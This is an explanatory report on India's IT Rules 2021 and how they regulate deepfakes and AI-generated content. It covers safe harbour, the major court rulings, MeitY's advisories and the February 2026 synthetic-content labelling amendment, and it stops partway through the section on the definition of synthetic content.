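# India's IT Rules 2021 and the regulation of deepfakes and AI

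## Safe harbour and the structure of the 2021 Rules

India has no general statute on artificial intelligence. The government regulates deepfakes (realistic forged images, audio or video, usually of real people) and other AI-generated content mainly through the IT Rules, formally the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021. A government department, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), issued them on 25 February 2021 under the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), and has amended them repeatedly. Since 20 February 2026, the rules have required online services to label synthetic content.

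Most of the Rules apply to the companies that carry content and affect the people who make it only indirectly. They do so through an exemption called safe harbour, which protects an online service from liability for what its users post. A service keeps the exemption by performing the duties that the Rules set out, known in Indian law as due diligence.

### Who is an intermediary

Only an "intermediary" can claim safe harbour. Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act defines an intermediary, in relation to any particular electronic record, as a person who receives, stores or transmits that record on behalf of someone else, or who provides any service with respect to it. The section's examples include telecom and internet providers, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces and cyber cafes, but not social media. Parliament passed the Act in 2000, and as *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation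 Regulation in India* (2023) points out, social media platforms come under it only because what they do with users' content fits the definition.

The phrase "any particular" matters a good deal, because it attaches the status to a record and not to a company. A newspaper's website is an intermediary for its readers' comments and a publisher of its reporters' articles, on the same page. A video platform is an intermediary for a clip that a user uploads, but not for a series that it commissioned itself. (A chatbot that composes its own answer is much harder to place.)

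### Section 79 and what it costs to lose it

Section 79(1) of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (reproduced in full on Indian Kanoon) exempts an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it hosts or makes available. The exemption applies despite any other law, so it covers both civil claims and criminal charges, subject to subsections (2) and (3).

Subsection (2) sets the conditions for safe harbour. The intermediary must either limit itself to providing access to a system that transmits or temporarily stores other people's information, or refrain from initiating the transmission, selecting its recipients, or selecting or modifying its content. In either case, it must also observe due diligence and any guidelines the Central Government prescribes. The IT Rules regulate intermediaries through this last requirement.

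Under a proviso in the Rules, a platform does not breach the conditions by removing prohibited content, whether on its own initiative or after a complaint. Such a platform might otherwise seem to fail the second test, because deleting posts is a way of selecting them. The Rules are less clear about whether a platform passes that test if its feed ranks posts and determines who sees each one.

Subsection (3) removes the exemption in subsection (1) in two situations. The first is when the intermediary conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act. The second is when it has "actual knowledge", or is notified by the government or one of its agencies, that someone is using material on its systems to commit an unlawful act, but fails to remove the material "expeditiously".

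When a platform loses safe harbour, it loses a defence to claims over what its users post, but its liability still has to be proved under some other law. Section 79 itself creates no offence. People often describe the loss as if it were a conviction. *The Information Technology Act 2000*, a guide by the government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), leaves out the step of proving liability when it says that an intermediary that fails in due diligence becomes "liable for the third-party information". Suppose a user uploads a forged video in which a businesswoman appears to admit to fraud, and she sues both the user and the platform for defamation. If the platform has safe harbour, her claim against it fails at the outset. If it doesn't, she still has to prove that the platform published a defamatory statement about her, and the platform can raise any defence that defamation law allows.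 The platform can no longer end the case early, which matters a great deal to a company hosting millions of such clips.

Under Rule 7 of the IT Rules, a platform that breaches any of the Rules loses its exemption under Section 79. In July 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court in a filing that Twitter had lost this protection because it had not appointed the officers the new Rules required. But Section 79 does not let a ministry withdraw the exemption by announcement. When someone sues or prosecutes the company, the court hearing that case decides whether the company met the conditions. It is far from clear that a judge would remove a platform's protection for every post on it because one required position was vacant.

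### Actual knowledge after *Shreya Singhal*

An emailed complaint could give a platform "actual knowledge" if the term is read literally. The platform would then have to decide whether the post was unlawful, and would bear the risk if it guessed wrong. Deleting the post would avoid both the decision and the risk. According to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, research in India and elsewhere has found that platforms of all sizes often honour invalid complaints. One early study traced most such complaints to businesses trying to hurt competitors.

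The Supreme Court removed much of that pressure in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*, decided on 24 March 2015. The case is best known for striking down Section 66A of the IT Act, which had made "grossly offensive" messages a crime. In the same judgment Justice Nariman, writing for a bench of two, narrowed Section 79. An intermediary has actual knowledge only when it learns of a court order or government notification telling it to remove the material. The order or notification must stay within the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows limits on speech, such as public order, defamation, decency and the security of the State. The Court reasoned that companies receiving millions of requests cannot judge which ones are legitimate.

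WILMap's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, an entry in Stanford's map of intermediary liability laws, describes the ruling's result as protection unless a company disobeys an order from an adjudicatory body. That captures the main point, that a private complaint is not enough, but omits government notification, which has become the more contested of the two triggers. X Corp (formerly Twitter) asked the Karnataka High Court, in a petition reproduced by Indian Kanoon, to declare that Section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to issue blocking orders.

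The ruling also has limits when private parties complain. In *MySpace v Super Cassettes* (2016), the Delhi High Court held that a copyright owner can give a platform actual knowledge by identifying specific infringing works, without first going to court. The IT Rules also provide a way around *Shreya Singhal* for intimate and forged images. Under Rule 3(2)(b), a person who appears in a nude or sexual image, or who is impersonated with "artificially morphed images", can complain directly to the service, which must act within a fixed time. Ignoring the complaint is a failure of due diligence under subsection (2), so the complainant does not need to show actual knowledge under subsection (3). Whether this is consistent with the 2015 judgment is debatable, but Indian law had a removal procedure for at least some deepfakes in February 2021, well before any minister proposed rules on AI.

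### Section 69A orders

Section 69A of the IT Act, by contrast, empowers the Central Government to order an intermediary or a government agency to block public access to information. It may do so only to protect the sovereignty and integrity of India, its defence, the security of the State, friendly relations with foreign states or public order, or to prevent incitement to serious offences connected with these. Officials must record their reasons in writing. Under the Blocking Rules of 2009, a committee examines each request, and officials must make reasonable efforts to find and hear the person or intermediary responsible for the content. In an emergency, officials can block the content first and bring the matter to the committee within 48 hours. An intermediary that disobeys a blocking order commits an offence carrying up to seven years in prison, whereas one that ignores a notice under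 Section 79 only exposes itself to legal claims from others.

In *Shreya Singhal* the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A because its grounds were narrow and its procedure contained safeguards. The Delhi High Court has since read the section broadly. On 16 June 2026, after leaks of the national medical entrance examination, the government blocked the whole of Telegram, a messaging service with some 150 million Indian users, for six days. Three days later the court upheld the block. *No Safe Harbour* (Narayan, 2026) explains that the court allowed the government to block a platform as a piece of information because the Act's definition of "information" includes software and code, and a platform consists of both.

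Narayan, a lawyer, finds this strained. The textual argument is good, because Section 69A covers information stored or hosted "in any computer resource", and a platform looks much more like the resource than the information. Narayan's further claim, that the power had gone undiscovered for eighteen years, is weaker, because the government cited Section 69A when it banned TikTok and 58 other apps in June 2020. A court first endorsed this use of the power in 2026. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, considers the holding defensible on the statute's text but objects that the judges supplied no limiting principle. This objection seems more serious, because under the court's reasoning it is hard to name a service that the government could not block.

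### The Rules of February 2021

The power to make the IT Rules comes from Section 87 of the IT Act. The study notes *Intermediary Rules 2021* identify two relevant clauses. Section 87(2)(z) concerns the procedure for blocking under Section 69A, and Section 87(2)(zg) concerns the guidelines that intermediaries must follow under Section 79. Neither mentions newspapers or films. A rule that goes beyond the power in its parent statute is ultra vires, and therefore invalid, and critics have made this argument against the Rules since they appeared.

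The 2021 Rules replaced an earlier set from 2011. PIB's *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules* (2021), the government's press release, describes "elaborate consultation with the public and stakeholders". This is fair for the part on intermediaries, since MeitY published a draft in December 2018 and received 171 comments and 80 counter-comments, according to SFLC.in, a digital-rights group. But SFLC.in objects that the government added the part on news and streaming without consulting anyone affected, contrary to its own policy of publishing drafts for at least 30 days.

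The duties of every intermediary are in Rule 3. Under Rule 3(1)(b) a service must tell its users not to post certain kinds of content and, since an amendment of October 2022, must also make "reasonable efforts" to cause them not to. Leaving aside some later entries on gaming, the list covers content that

- belongs to someone else, or infringes a patent, trademark, copyright or other proprietary right;
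- is obscene, pornographic or paedophilic, invades privacy (including bodily privacy), harasses on the basis of gender, is racially or ethnically objectionable, encourages money laundering or gambling, or promotes enmity between religious or caste groups with intent to incite violence;
- is harmful to children;
- deceives the recipient about its origin, or knowingly passes on misinformation;
- impersonates another person;
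- threatens the unity, security or sovereignty of India, its foreign relations or public order;
- contains a virus or other malicious code;
- violates any law in force.

In 2023 MeitY extended the misinformation entry to cover anything about the Central Government's business that a government fact check unit marked as false. The Bombay High Court struck down this addition in 2024.

The entries on impersonation and misinformation already cover a typical political deepfake, so the forged video of a minister was prohibited content years before the Rules mentioned synthetic media. A platform does not lose its safe harbour merely because it hosts a prohibited video. The company must have warned users and made the required reasonable efforts, and under Rule 3(1)(d), which follows *Shreya Singhal*, it must remove the video when it receives a court order or government notification. The 2022 amendment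 left open how much searching "reasonable efforts" involves before then.

Each service must also appoint a grievance officer to receive complaints. The 2021 text allowed 24 hours to acknowledge a complaint and 15 days to resolve it. In February 2026 MeitY shortened several time limits. According to the ministry's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules* (2026), services now have three hours, down from 36, to remove content after an official order, and two hours, down from 24, to remove intimate or morphed images. They must also remind users of their terms every three months instead of once a year (SCC Online, 2026).

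Rule 4 puts further duties on a "significant social media intermediary", a social media service with more than five million registered users in India. It must employ a chief compliance officer, a contact person available to the police around the clock and a grievance officer, all resident in India. It must also publish monthly reports on complaints and removals, and should "endeavour" to use automated tools that find child sexual abuse material. The compliance officer can be personally liable in proceedings over users' content if the company has neglected its due diligence. This is perhaps the most onerous part of the Rules for a foreign company, because it exposes an employee to action in Indian courts.

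### Tracing the first sender

Rule 4(2) requires large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message, meaning the first person to send it. If that person is abroad, the first sender in India counts instead. A court or an authorised official can demand the name only to investigate or prevent certain serious offences, including rape, child sexual abuse, and offences against state security or public order, and only if no less intrusive method would work. The service does not have to hand over the content of any message.

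WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, asking the judges to declare that it violates the constitutional guarantees of equality, free expression, freedom to carry on a business, and life and liberty, as SCC Online's *Whatsapp challenges Intermediary Rules* (2021) reports. Its central argument rests on end-to-end encryption, in which only the phones of the sender and the recipient hold the keys, and the company's servers relay text that they cannot decode. Because nobody can know in advance which message the police will ask about, WhatsApp would have to make every message in India traceable, including those of people using the service lawfully, as ThePrint quotes its petition. JURIST's *India high court issues notice to government in WhatsApp challenge* (2021) adds that this would mean collecting and storing data on billions of messages a day. WhatsApp argues that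 such collection fails the test of legality, necessity and proportionality that the Supreme Court set for intrusions on privacy in *Puttaswamy v Union of India*.

The government answered that no fundamental right is absolute and that Rule 4(2) is a reasonable restriction for grave crimes. Officials have also suggested that a service could attach to each message a hash, a short code computed from its content, and later search for the earliest match. A hash would not reveal the text to someone who did not already have it. But the hash changes completely if someone alters one character before forwarding the message, and the company would still have to keep a record for everybody's messages.

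The two sides are partly addressing different issues. The safeguards in Rule 4(2) limit when an official may ask who first sent a message, but WhatsApp objects to the system it must build before any request arrives, however narrow the grounds for requests are. The government's case would be far stronger if there were a method that worked only on the messages under investigation, but no one has produced one.

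NDTV's *Explained* (2024) reports that, at a hearing in April 2024, WhatsApp warned that breaking its encryption would mean the end of the platform in India, while the judges remarked that privacy is not absolute and called for a balance. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (2026).

### The code for news and streaming

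The third part of the Rules, which the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers, applies to online news publishers and streaming services. Rule 9(1) requires them to follow a Code of Ethics. Under the Code, news publishers must follow the Press Council's norms of journalistic conduct and the programme code for cable television, while streaming services must give their titles age ratings. Rule 9(3) sets up three levels of complaint handling: first the publisher, then an industry body, and finally a committee of government officials.

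These publishers answer for their own material, so safe harbour does not protect them and they lose nothing if it is withdrawn. It is difficult to see how a power to write guidelines for intermediaries extends to a code for editors. On 14 August 2021 the Bombay High Court, in *Nikhil Mangesh Wagle vs Union Of India* (2021), suspended Rules 9(1) and 9(3) until it could hear the case fully. According to Indian Broadcasting World, the judges found that compulsory adherence to the Code breached the petitioners' right to free speech and that Rule 9 went beyond the scope of the IT Act. The finding was provisional; Bar and Bench's *Adherence to Code of Ethics under Rule 9 of IT Rules stayed* quotes the court calling Rule 9 "prima facie an intrusion" on Article 19 rights. The court declined to suspend Rule 14, on the government committee, or Rule 16, on emergency blocking. A month later the Madras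 High Court suspended the same two provisions on a petition by the musician T.M. Krishna, as Jus Scriptum Law's *Unified Hearing on IT Rules, 2021* recounts.

Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court transfers challenges to IT Rules 2021* (2024) describes the Bombay, Madras and Kerala High Courts as having stayed "the IT Rules 2021". The Bombay and Madras orders were much narrower and did not affect the duties of intermediaries.

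By then publishers, platforms and individuals had filed at least 17 challenges around the country. On 22 March 2024 the Supreme Court of India, in *Union of India versus Foundation for Independent Journalism*, moved the petitions to the Delhi High Court to avoid contradictory judgments. It also disposed of the government's appeals against the interim orders without ruling on them, leaving the government free to ask the Delhi court for relief. The suspensions therefore stayed in place, and the main question appears still to be undecided. In March 2026 MeitY published draft amendments covering "digital media oversight" in *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), with comments due by 14 April.

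### Appeals committees and online games

Before it turned to AI, MeitY used the Rules for two other purposes that the IT Act does not mention. First, on 28 October 2022, it added Rule 3A, which created the Grievance Appellate Committees. Users can appeal a grievance officer's decision online within 30 days, whether the platform removed a post or refused to remove one. A panel of three members appointed by the Central Government hears the appeal and should try to decide it within another 30 days, and the platform must comply. Three such panels began work in early 2023. For users, an appeal is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. But it also lets government appointees overrule a platform's decisions about lawful speech under its own terms, and the only basis for this power in the Act is the word "guidelines" in Section 79.

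The second addition, in April 2023, concerned online games played for money. MeitY planned to recognise industry-run self-regulatory bodies, which would certify a game as permissible if it involved no wagering on an outcome. Gaming companies would then have to display the certification, verify players' identities and refrain from lending them money to play. These provisions looked odd in rules about carrying other people's content, and the Constitution gives the states power over betting and gambling. The duties were to start three months after MeitY had recognised at least three bodies, but it never recognised any.

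In August 2025 Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, which bans online money games, whether of skill or chance, and punishes those who offer them with up to three years in prison. That leaves the self-regulatory bodies with no real-money games to certify. However, SCC Online's February 2026 summary of Rule 3, as newly amended for synthetic content, still listed "online gaming intermediary" among the services with duties under the rule.

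## What the ministry can require by rule and by advisory

The appeals committees and the gaming provisions both relied on MeitY's power to write guidelines for intermediaries, but neither led to a court ruling on the limits of that power. A court did rule on them after the ministry used the same power in April 2023 to police statements about the government. When deepfakes became a political issue in November 2023, MeitY sent platforms advisories, and it did not amend the Rules again until October 2025.

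### Statute, rule and advisory

A court can strike down a statute only for violating the Constitution, but it can also strike down a ministry's rule for exceeding the power that Parliament delegated. Section 87 of the IT Act requires the government to publish its rules in the official gazette and lay them before each House for thirty days of sitting. The two Houses can together amend or annul a rule, but it doesn't need their approval and is usually in force by the time they see it.

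*CCG NLUD's Written Submission* (Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the National Law University in Delhi, distinguishes two ways a rule can be ultra vires. Its content may fall outside the subject Parliament delegated, or the ministry may have skipped a mandatory step in making it.

An advisory is a letter from a ministry. The IT Act sets no procedure for issuing one, and MeitY does not have to consult anyone about it, publish it or present it to Parliament.

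### The fact check unit

On 6 April 2023 MeitY extended the misinformation entry in Rule 3(1)(b)(v) to require platforms to make reasonable efforts to stop users posting anything about "any business of the Central Government" that an official fact check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. If a comedian claimed in a sketch that a new highway cost twice the official figure, and the unit marked the claim as false, the comedian would have no right to a hearing before the unit or to appeal its decision. A platform that left the sketch up would risk losing its safe harbour.

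Legally, that risk was smaller than it looked, because a wrong figure about a highway rarely gives anyone grounds to sue or prosecute. But companies could not be sure a court would limit the loss of safe harbour to a single post.

The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court four days after it appeared, and the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines followed in June. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, Kamra argued that the phrase "business of the Central Government" was vague, that the amendment restricted speech on grounds outside Article 19(2), and that it made the government both judge and prosecutor. The government called the petition premature and said that the unit would work from evidence, the public had an interest in stopping false news, and anyone whose post was removed could go to court.

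The two judges split on 31 January 2024. Justice Patel would have struck the amendment down. He found the term "misleading" entirely subjective, noted that the government had not shown how the unit would operate, and described platforms as a "vulnerable segment" that would remove posts to protect their safe harbour. Justice Gokhale thought the challenge rested on fear of abuse that might never happen. She read the amendment as covering only patently untrue information, not satire or opinion, and as removing a platform's safe harbour only if it kept up material that Article 19(2) already allows the State to restrict.

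Justice Gokhale upheld the amendment by reading it narrowly. If the unit's finding affects only posts that could already be restricted under Article 19(2), it is hard to see what the amendment added.

The judges disagreed "on every aspect of the matter", according to the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), so the court's chief justice referred the case to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar. In March 2024 Justice Chandurkar refused to block the unit while he considered the case, reasoning that its actions could be reversed if the amendment was struck down. The government set up the unit on 20 March, a month before voting began in the general election. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day.

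In *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India*, Justice Chandurkar (2024) sided with Justice Patel on 20 September. He found that the amendment violated the rights to equality, free expression and freedom to practise a profession, and that it went beyond the IT Act. He also found that "fake, false or misleading" was undefined and would therefore chill speech. He rejected the idea that the State must ensure citizens receive only true information, and saw no reason to test a statement online that the government would leave alone in a newspaper. On 26 September, a bench of two judges, including Justice Gokhale, who had voted to uphold the amendment, formally struck it down.

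Parliament could correct the excess of power by amending the IT Act, but it could not correct a breach of Article 19 through an ordinary statute.

The government filed an appeal in December 2024, according to The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*. The Supreme Court took up the appeal on 10 March 2026. Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* reports that the judges sent the case to a bench of three and refused to suspend the Bombay ruling, so the amendment remains void for now. According to The Wire's account of the hearing, when the petitioners asked who decides what is fake, the government replied, "when we see it, we know it is fake". That answer somewhat supports Justice Patel's complaint about subjectivity. The judges also said they would set principles for curbing misinformation online, so their decision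 may apply well beyond the unit. The government has since asked the Court to hear the appeal together with the challenges to its removal notices.

### The advisories of 2023

In early November 2023 a video spread that appeared to show the film actor Rashmika Mandanna entering a lift. Someone had put her face on a clip of Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media user. Other actors called for legal action, and on 7 November MeitY sent an advisory to the large social media platforms.

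The ministry relied on existing law. It reminded platforms of their duty under Rule 3(1)(b) to make reasonable efforts against misinformation and impersonation. It also reminded them of Rule 3(2)(b), which then gave them 24 hours to act on a complaint about a morphed image, and cited Section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer with up to three years in prison. The Mandanna video fitted Rule 3(2)(b) almost exactly, and a complaint from her would have been enough to start the 24-hour period.

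The ministry presented this first letter as a reminder, but the letter also contained a new deadline. The ministry told platforms to remove misinformation and deepfakes within 36 hours of a report, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said that the report could come from a user. The Rules at that time set the 36-hour limit only for court orders and government notifications, and allowed 72 hours for most removal requests from users.

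MeitY wrote again on 26 December, this time to all intermediaries. It asked them to tell users in clear language what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits and which criminal penalties might apply. It also asked them to repeat the warning at every login and upload, whereas the Rules required a reminder once a year.

Delhi police arrested the maker of the Mandanna video in January 2024. They said he ran a fan page for the actor and wanted more followers. The police relied on the ordinary offences of forgery and identity theft, so they needed neither advisory.

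### The advisories of March 2024

The next advisory followed a dispute over Google's chatbot, Gemini. In February 2024 a user asked it whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described some of his policies that way, but gave more guarded replies to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that Gemini had directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of the criminal code. Google said the tool was not always reliable on political topics.

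The minister's claim is doubtful because Rule 3(1)(b) concerns what an intermediary's users post, and no user had written Gemini's answer. If Google was the author, the rule did not apply. Treating Google as an intermediary for its own model's output would let it claim safe harbour for that output, which was presumably not the minister's aim.

On 1 March, MeitY sent an advisory that avoided the problem by addressing "intermediaries" and "platforms" together. They were to

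- ensure that AI models on their services did not let users post or share unlawful content, and did not permit bias, discrimination or threats to the integrity of elections;
- obtain the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any model that was still under testing or unreliable;
- label such a model's output as possibly wrong, perhaps with a pop-up asking for the user's consent;
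- attach a permanent label or identifier to synthetic content that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, so that investigators could trace where it came from;
- report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

The second item was the problem. All language models make mistakes, so "unreliable", read literally, covered every one on the market. MeitY didn't say which office would grant permission, by what criteria, or within what time. Neither the IT Act nor the Rules required anyone to get approval before releasing software.

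Founders and investors in India and the United States attacked the plan as a licensing regime that would favour large companies. Chandrasekhar replied on 4 March that the permission requirement was for significant platforms and would not apply to start-ups. He also described the process as a kind of insurance for companies against consumer lawsuits. But the advisory did not exempt start-ups, and the ministry's permission would not have protected anyone from a lawsuit, since no statute gave it that effect. He had already said that the advisory was not legally binding but signalled the future of regulation.

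MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept nearly everything else, including the warnings about unreliable output, the clauses on bias and elections, and the identifier for synthetic content. The ministry wanted the identifier to show who had later altered a file. This provision was the closest thing India had to an AI labelling rule for almost two years, until the February 2026 amendment put labelling into the Rules themselves.

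### Whether an advisory binds

The argument that advisories are not binding starts with Section 79 of the IT Act, which refers to guidelines that the government may "prescribe". Section 2 defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules, and an advisory is a letter rather than a rule. Sarkar and colleagues add that Section 79(3) covers notices of particular unlawful content, whereas an advisory usually gives a general instruction to a whole class of companies.

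They also argue that *Shreya Singhal* requires a "notification", which Article 13 of the Constitution lists as a form of law. This point seems weaker because the same list includes orders, and the items on it count as law only if they have the force of law, which is what is in dispute.

Much of the advisories' content restates duties platforms already have under the Rules. A platform that ignores a deepfake complaint, for example, breaches Rule 3(2)(b) whether or not MeitY has written to it. The ministry says the advisories only remind platforms of such duties and create no new ones. If so, the advisories have no force of their own, and a court would judge a platform by the Rules alone. But some parts went beyond existing duties, such as reminding users at every login and seeking permission for AI models.

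An advisory could still matter indirectly, because the Rules do not define "reasonable efforts" and a judge deciding whether a platform had made them might well consider what the ministry had told it to do. Having ignored repeated advisories about deepfakes would put a company in a worse position.

Platforms' reasons for complying with advisories are mostly practical. Law firms that advise them describe the consequences of ignoring an advisory as reputational (JSA, 2026) or political (King Stubb & Kasiva). The same ministry makes the Rules and can order blocking under Section 69A, and a large platform's compliance officer can face proceedings personally. Adding a warning under a chatbot's answers is a small burden by comparison. On 12 March 2024, between the two AI advisories, Google announced that Gemini would decline many election questions in India. Google had already planned similar limits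 in the United States, so the advisory may not have been the cause.

Compliance was far from complete. A commentary on Mondaq notes that the AI advisories lacked statutory force and that the government did not enforce them thoroughly. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) observes that platforms could contest or delay with no defined legal consequence.

### Draft Rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed draft Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to follow any document the ministry issues about their duties in Part II of the Rules, including orders, codes of practice, advisories and clarifications. Compliance would form part of due diligence under Section 79. Each document would have to be in writing, name its legal basis, specify who must do what, and be consistent with the Act and the Rules.

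MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. This argument has some merit, because platforms already receive advisories and have to guess how seriously to take them. The March 2024 advisory would have been better if its drafters had been required to name a legal basis for the permission requirement.

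The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on the day of publication. ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026) quotes its warning that a platform might lose its safe harbour for any failure to follow any instrument, "however vague, however rapidly issued". The foundation expects platforms to respond by removing too much content.

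SFLC.in's *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* (2026) focuses on procedure. Rules go before Parliament but advisories do not, so the draft would let MeitY use advisories to create binding duties without parliamentary scrutiny. The ministry would not have to publish the advisories either. As an example, SFLC.in says the government never published the directions to install its Sanchar Saathi app on all devices.

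The Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and civil society groups together on human rights, asked the government to withdraw the draft or revise it substantially. Its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) argues that platforms would come to treat an administrative preference like a lawful order. The statement somewhat overstates the change, since it describes platforms as having to act only on court orders and government notices, when Rule 3 already requires more than that.

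The last safeguard in draft Rule 3(4) is that an advisory would have to be consistent with the Rules, and what that means is the hardest question for the ministry. If an advisory can only repeat what the Rules already require, the draft rule achieves very little. If it can add duties that do not contradict the Rules, the ministry would be making law by advisory, and the Act's definition of "prescribed" is an obstacle to that. The draft's use of the word "operationalisation" suggests that advisories could add duties.

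SFLC.in says that the advisory on AI models would be binding if MeitY reissued it under the new rule. That is probably right for the labels, which MeitY could present as a way of carrying out the duty to fight misinformation, but much less likely for the permission requirement, which implements nothing in Part II. A platform could ask a High Court to quash such a direction under Article 226 of the Constitution, as JSA notes. But unless the court suspended the direction, the platform would risk its safe harbour while it waited for a ruling. Critics disagree about how much protection it could lose. ThePrint describes liability for all content on the platform, while Sarkar and colleagues describe a loss of immunity for the particular content concerned.

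Sarkar and colleagues consider the draft ultra vires in both substance and procedure. Their argument on substance is stronger, and the Bombay ruling on the fact check unit supports it, because there too the ministry had tied safe harbour to later decisions by officials. On procedure, they say that laying rules before Parliament is mandatory and that the draft evades this requirement. The Supreme Court's case law is less favourable than they suggest. In *Atlas Cycle Industries v State of Haryana*, the court held that failure to lay an order before Parliament did not invalidate it, though that case involved a simpler clause in another Act.

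On 22 August 2026, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported, citing an official, that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package. It appears not to have done so by early December. Meanwhile, the government has kept sending letters. A November letter asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). A December letter asked platforms to tell users about removal notices.

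### Changing the Act instead

A new statute would remove the doubts about delegated power. In March 2023 Chandrasekhar presented plans for a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act. The new act would have set different rules for different kinds of intermediary and regulated high-risk AI, and Chandrasekhar also asked whether online services should have safe harbour at all. The government did not introduce a bill before the 2024 election, and in late 2026 officials were still discussing amendments to the IT Act.

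The India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025, took the opposite approach. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing statutes on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime could deal with many of the risks. The Guidelines are voluntary. They acknowledge that the IT Act's definition of an intermediary predates generative AI, and that safe harbour does not seem to fit many systems that generate or modify content. Relying on existing law therefore leaves the Gemini problem of February 2024 unresolved. The committee recommended clarifying how the Act applies to the companies that build and deploy such systems.

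A year later the government was considering a change to Section 79. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), citing unnamed officials, describes a plan to withdraw blanket safe harbour from social media platforms that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts. Services that only carry messages between users would keep it. The officials argued that a company that decides what people see is no longer just a pipeline. They said the talks were preliminary and the change would require consultation, then an amendment to the Act. The ministry was also studying whether platforms should give advance notice of major product changes, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*.

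One official told Business Standard that users should be able to ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves, because most such removals now require a police complaint or a court order. Rule 3(2)(b) has given users that right since 2021. If government officials don't know this, the rule is presumably not working well, but enforcing it may fix that.

MeitY enforces due diligence under the Rules through the threat of losing safe harbour. Nearly every large social network ranks posts, so the larger plan would remove safe harbour from nearly all of them at once. The threat would then have no force against the companies the ministry most wants to regulate, and Parliament would have to replace it with direct duties and penalties.

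## Synthetic content: what must be labelled, and by whom

Changing Section 79 would take an Act of Parliament, but MeitY already has the power to make rules. In February 2026 it used that power to make labelling synthetic content a condition of safe harbour. It had requested such labels by letter two years earlier.

### The October 2025 draft

MeitY published a first draft, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, for comment on 22 October 2025. The draft defined "synthetically generated information" (SGI) as information artificially or algorithmically created or altered on a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The IT Act counts text as information, so this definition covered a chatbot's essay. Read literally, it also covered a photograph that a phone had brightened automatically.

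Under the draft, any intermediary offering a tool that could produce synthetic content would have had to label every item made with it. The label had to cover at least 10% of the visible area, or come during the first 10% of an audio recording. On a video 1,080 pixels tall, that is a band 108 pixels deep across the full width. For a ten-hour audiobook read by a synthetic voice, the rule could have meant an hour of disclosure, although the word "during" might have allowed a short announcement somewhere in that hour. The draft also called for "metadata" to be visible on the content, but metadata is normally stored inside a file, where viewers don't see it.

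Large social media platforms would have had to ask every uploader whether the content was synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and display a label if it was.

According to a summary by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, the ministry's explanatory note cited the growing misuse of deepfakes to spread misinformation on social platforms. The firm warned of label fatigue, where people see so many labels that they stop reading them, and preferred labels that depend on the risk. WITNESS (2025), an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, also welcomed the aim but opposed blunt labels. It wanted rules graded by risk and built on C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin and later edits in tamper-evident metadata.

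Technology companies worried mainly about routine edits, according to TelecomLive's *AI labelling rules to ease burden on routine edits*. King Stubb & Kasiva's *India's New IT Rules on Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation and The Fifth Elephant, a technology community, also feared the rules would catch image compression, phone camera filters and even autocorrect. The law firm presents this as a criticism of the exclusions in the final rules. But the two groups spoke during the consultation, and the October draft had no exclusions, so the objection fits the draft's definition better.

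This objection changed the text more than any other. MeitY limited the definition to sound and images of people or events, and excluded routine editing. It also dropped the 10% requirement and made metadata mandatory only where technically feasible. The argument for grading by risk had less effect. The final rules do separate unlawful synthetic content, which tools must block, from the rest, but a toothpaste advertisement with a synthetic presenter still needs the same label as a synthetic news clip. The blocking duty did not appear in the October draft, so respondents could not have scrutinised it during the consultation.

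### The definition in force

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Content must meet several tests to count as synthetically generated information (SGI) under Rule 2(1)(wa). SCC Online lists these tests in close to the official wording.

Synthetic content must be audio, visual or audio-visual. It must have been created or altered "artificially or algorithmically" using a computer, whether with AI or ordinary editing software. It must also appear "real, authentic or true" and portray an individual or event in a way that is, or is likely to seem, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

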